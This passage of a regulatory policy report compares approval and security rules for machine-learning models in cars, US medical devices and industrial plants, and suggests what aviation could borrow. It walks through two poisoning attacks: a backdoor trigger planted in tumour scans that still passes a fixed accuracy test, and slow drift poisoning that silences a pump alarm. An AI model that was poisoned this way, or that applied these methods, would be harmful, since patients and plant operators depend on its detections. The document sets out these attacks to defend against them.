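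FDA announced its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* also treats that version as final, but the National Law Review dates the final guidance to August 2025. The later document is probably a revised edition, and a company should check which version is current before drafting a plan.

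Suppose a company's plan allows it to retrain a tumour detector every year on scans from new hospitals, provided the new model finds at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed test set. Someone at one hospital adds a small bright mark to 300 scans that show tumours and labels those scans healthy. The new model learns to ignore tumours in scans with the mark, but it still finds 94% of the tumours in the test set because none of the test scans has the mark. The company can then release a model with a backdoor without breaking the plan.

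The plan therefore needs security conditions as well as an accuracy target. It could limit how many scans come from one source, require a second reader for new labels, and require the company to repeat its attack tests and backdoor search after each retraining.

The FDA's cybersecurity guidance makes this problem easier to overlook. It lists "a change to an algorithm without change to architecture/software structure/connectivity" among the changes generally unlikely to affect cybersecurity. The FDA asks for much less security documentation for such changes.

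Retraining can fit that description exactly, because it changes only the weights. The shortcut makes sense for a conventional formula, but retraining a learned model on new data gives an attacker a chance to poison it. The FDA intends to consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, so its reviewers can still ask about them, but a company should raise them without waiting to be asked.

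### Industrial plant: the owner decides

No single authority approves learned models for industrial plant. The owner usually decides whether to install one, although regulators of hazardous industries may have a say. CISA wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with other American agencies and partners in six other countries. It gives owners voluntary advice on using AI in operational technology, which is the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes.

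CISA names prompt injection, adversarial inputs and data poisoning, and recommends using MITRE's ATLAS database when assessing threats. It defines risk conventionally, as a combination of probability and consequences. It says owners should test a model on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems with real hardware, before connecting it to a working plant. CISA doesn't set a threshold for how well a model must resist attacks, and it notes that current AI standards mostly suit office computing.

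CISA's most useful advice is that the plant should send data out to the model without giving it a permanent way back in. The owner should also set minimum performance levels for the model and return to conventional automation or manual control when it falls below them. CISA is more cautious about models that control equipment directly, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. It also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.

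CISA's worked example is less helpful. In it, a fictional company considers a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk CISA lists for a wrong prediction is replacing equipment too early. An attacker would more likely want the model to miss a failure. The company judges success by downtime, maintenance costs and equipment effectiveness, none of which measures how the model performs under attack.

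CISA also tells owners to keep refining their models with new plant data, but an attacker can exploit this retraining. Suppose a model learns a pump's normal vibration from the previous month's readings and raises an alarm at 10% above normal. An attacker adds false readings that rise by 2% a month. The alarm never sounds, but after a year the level the model treats as normal is 1.02¹² ≈ 1.27 times the original, so the alarm now needs a reading about 40% above the original level. A model that was never retrained would have raised the alarm in the fifth month. The owner can keep using new data and still detect this drift by also comparing each reading with a fixed baseline.

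For conventional security, many owners use IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems. The owner groups assets with similar security needs into zones and identifies the connections between zones, called conduits. After assessing the risk, the owner gives each zone a target security level from 1 to 4, depending on the attacker it has to withstand. Level 2 is for deliberate attacks using simple means and general skills, while level 4 is for attacks using sophisticated means, large resources and specialist knowledge of control systems.

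The main parts of IEC 62443 on system and component security date from 2013 to 2020 and don't list evasion or poisoning. Zones can protect the server that holds the training data, but they can't block a false reading caused by tampering with the surface that a sensor measures, because that reading arrives through an authorised connection.

Parts of the series are already used outside industrial plant. The FDA accepts part 4-1, on secure product development, as one possible framework for medical devices. The developer of the runway detector could also use part 4-1 for its training software and labelling tools, which the aviation software standards cover less well than the code on the aircraft.

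### What aviation could borrow

Aviation could use the FDA's multi-patient harm view to assess effects across a fleet, which aviation's severity scale leaves out. The FDA bases this view on connections between devices. An aviation version should also account for shared models and shared training data, because a backdoor can spread through them without a connection between aircraft.

Aviation could also adopt the rule that an applicant assumes the worst case unless it can justify a milder rating for the product's whole life. Applicants could rarely justify assuming that attackers lack skill for an aircraft that may fly for decades. This rule would be stricter than grading attackers as IEC 62443 does, but applicants would have to add controls against some attacks that nobody ever tries.

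Aviation authorities could exchange information as car authorities do. UNECE requires each authority to tell the others, through a secure database, how it judges security measures and what minimum performance it accepts. The others have 14 days to comment. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) has gone further and published its procedures and criteria. A confidential exchange would suit EASA and the FAA better, because public test limits could help an attacker. It would make two authorities less likely to quietly set very different pass marks for the runway detector, though it wouldn't create a pass mark itself.

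Car manufacturers also have to confirm at least once a year that their security measures still work. For the runway detector, an equivalent check could be to attack a spare unit each year with the newest published methods, using recordings of landing approaches. This needs no remote connection to the aircraft and would cost far less than a flight trial.

Advance approval of changes is worth borrowing for narrow adjustments, such as changing the map check's tolerance within a tested range. It is riskier for retraining, because the authority would be approving a model that doesn't exist yet. It would also save only the authority's review time, because the developer would still have to retrain the model and repeat the tests.

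Other practices rely on conditions that aviation lacks. A car manufacturer may be able to send a corrected model to a million cars overnight, so it can accept some weaknesses that it expects to fix quickly. An airline has to load approved software onto each aircraft, which is slower, but a poisoned update also takes longer to reach the fleet.

A radiologist can study the original scan, compare it with an older one or order another. Human review is therefore a strong control if someone reviews each result, but it is weaker if the model decides which scans the radiologist looks at first. Pilots on an approach have about three minutes and many other tasks, so their review can't count as an equally strong control. Many plant owners can also stop a process when they distrust the model, which pilots can't do with an aircraft in flight.

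| | Cars | Medical devices in the US | Industrial plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | National approval authority | FDA | Usually the owner; sometimes a safety regulator |
| What the company must show before sale or use | Certified management system; risk assessment, measures and tests for each vehicle type | Safety and effectiveness; for cyber devices, a vulnerability plan, secure processes and a component inventory | No general duty for AI; CISA recommends staged tests and a fallback |
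| How it rates threats | Attack feasibility combined with impact under ISO/SAE 21434 | Exploitability and patient harm | Probability and consequences; target security levels under IEC 62443 |
| Attacks specific to machine learning | Not named in Regulation 155 | Named in the 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices | Named by CISA; not listed in the main IEC 62443 parts |
| Updates | Manufacturer notifies the authority of changes that affect security; the authority may reassess | Regular and urgent patches; some model changes approved in advance | Owner tests and installs them |
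| What aviation could borrow | Exchange of criteria between authorities; yearly confirmation that controls work | Analysis of harm to many people at once; worst-case exploitability; advance approval of narrow changes | One-way data flows; separate zones for training systems |
| What depends on other conditions | Quick remote correction of a whole fleet | A clinician with time to check each result | A process that the owner can stop safely |
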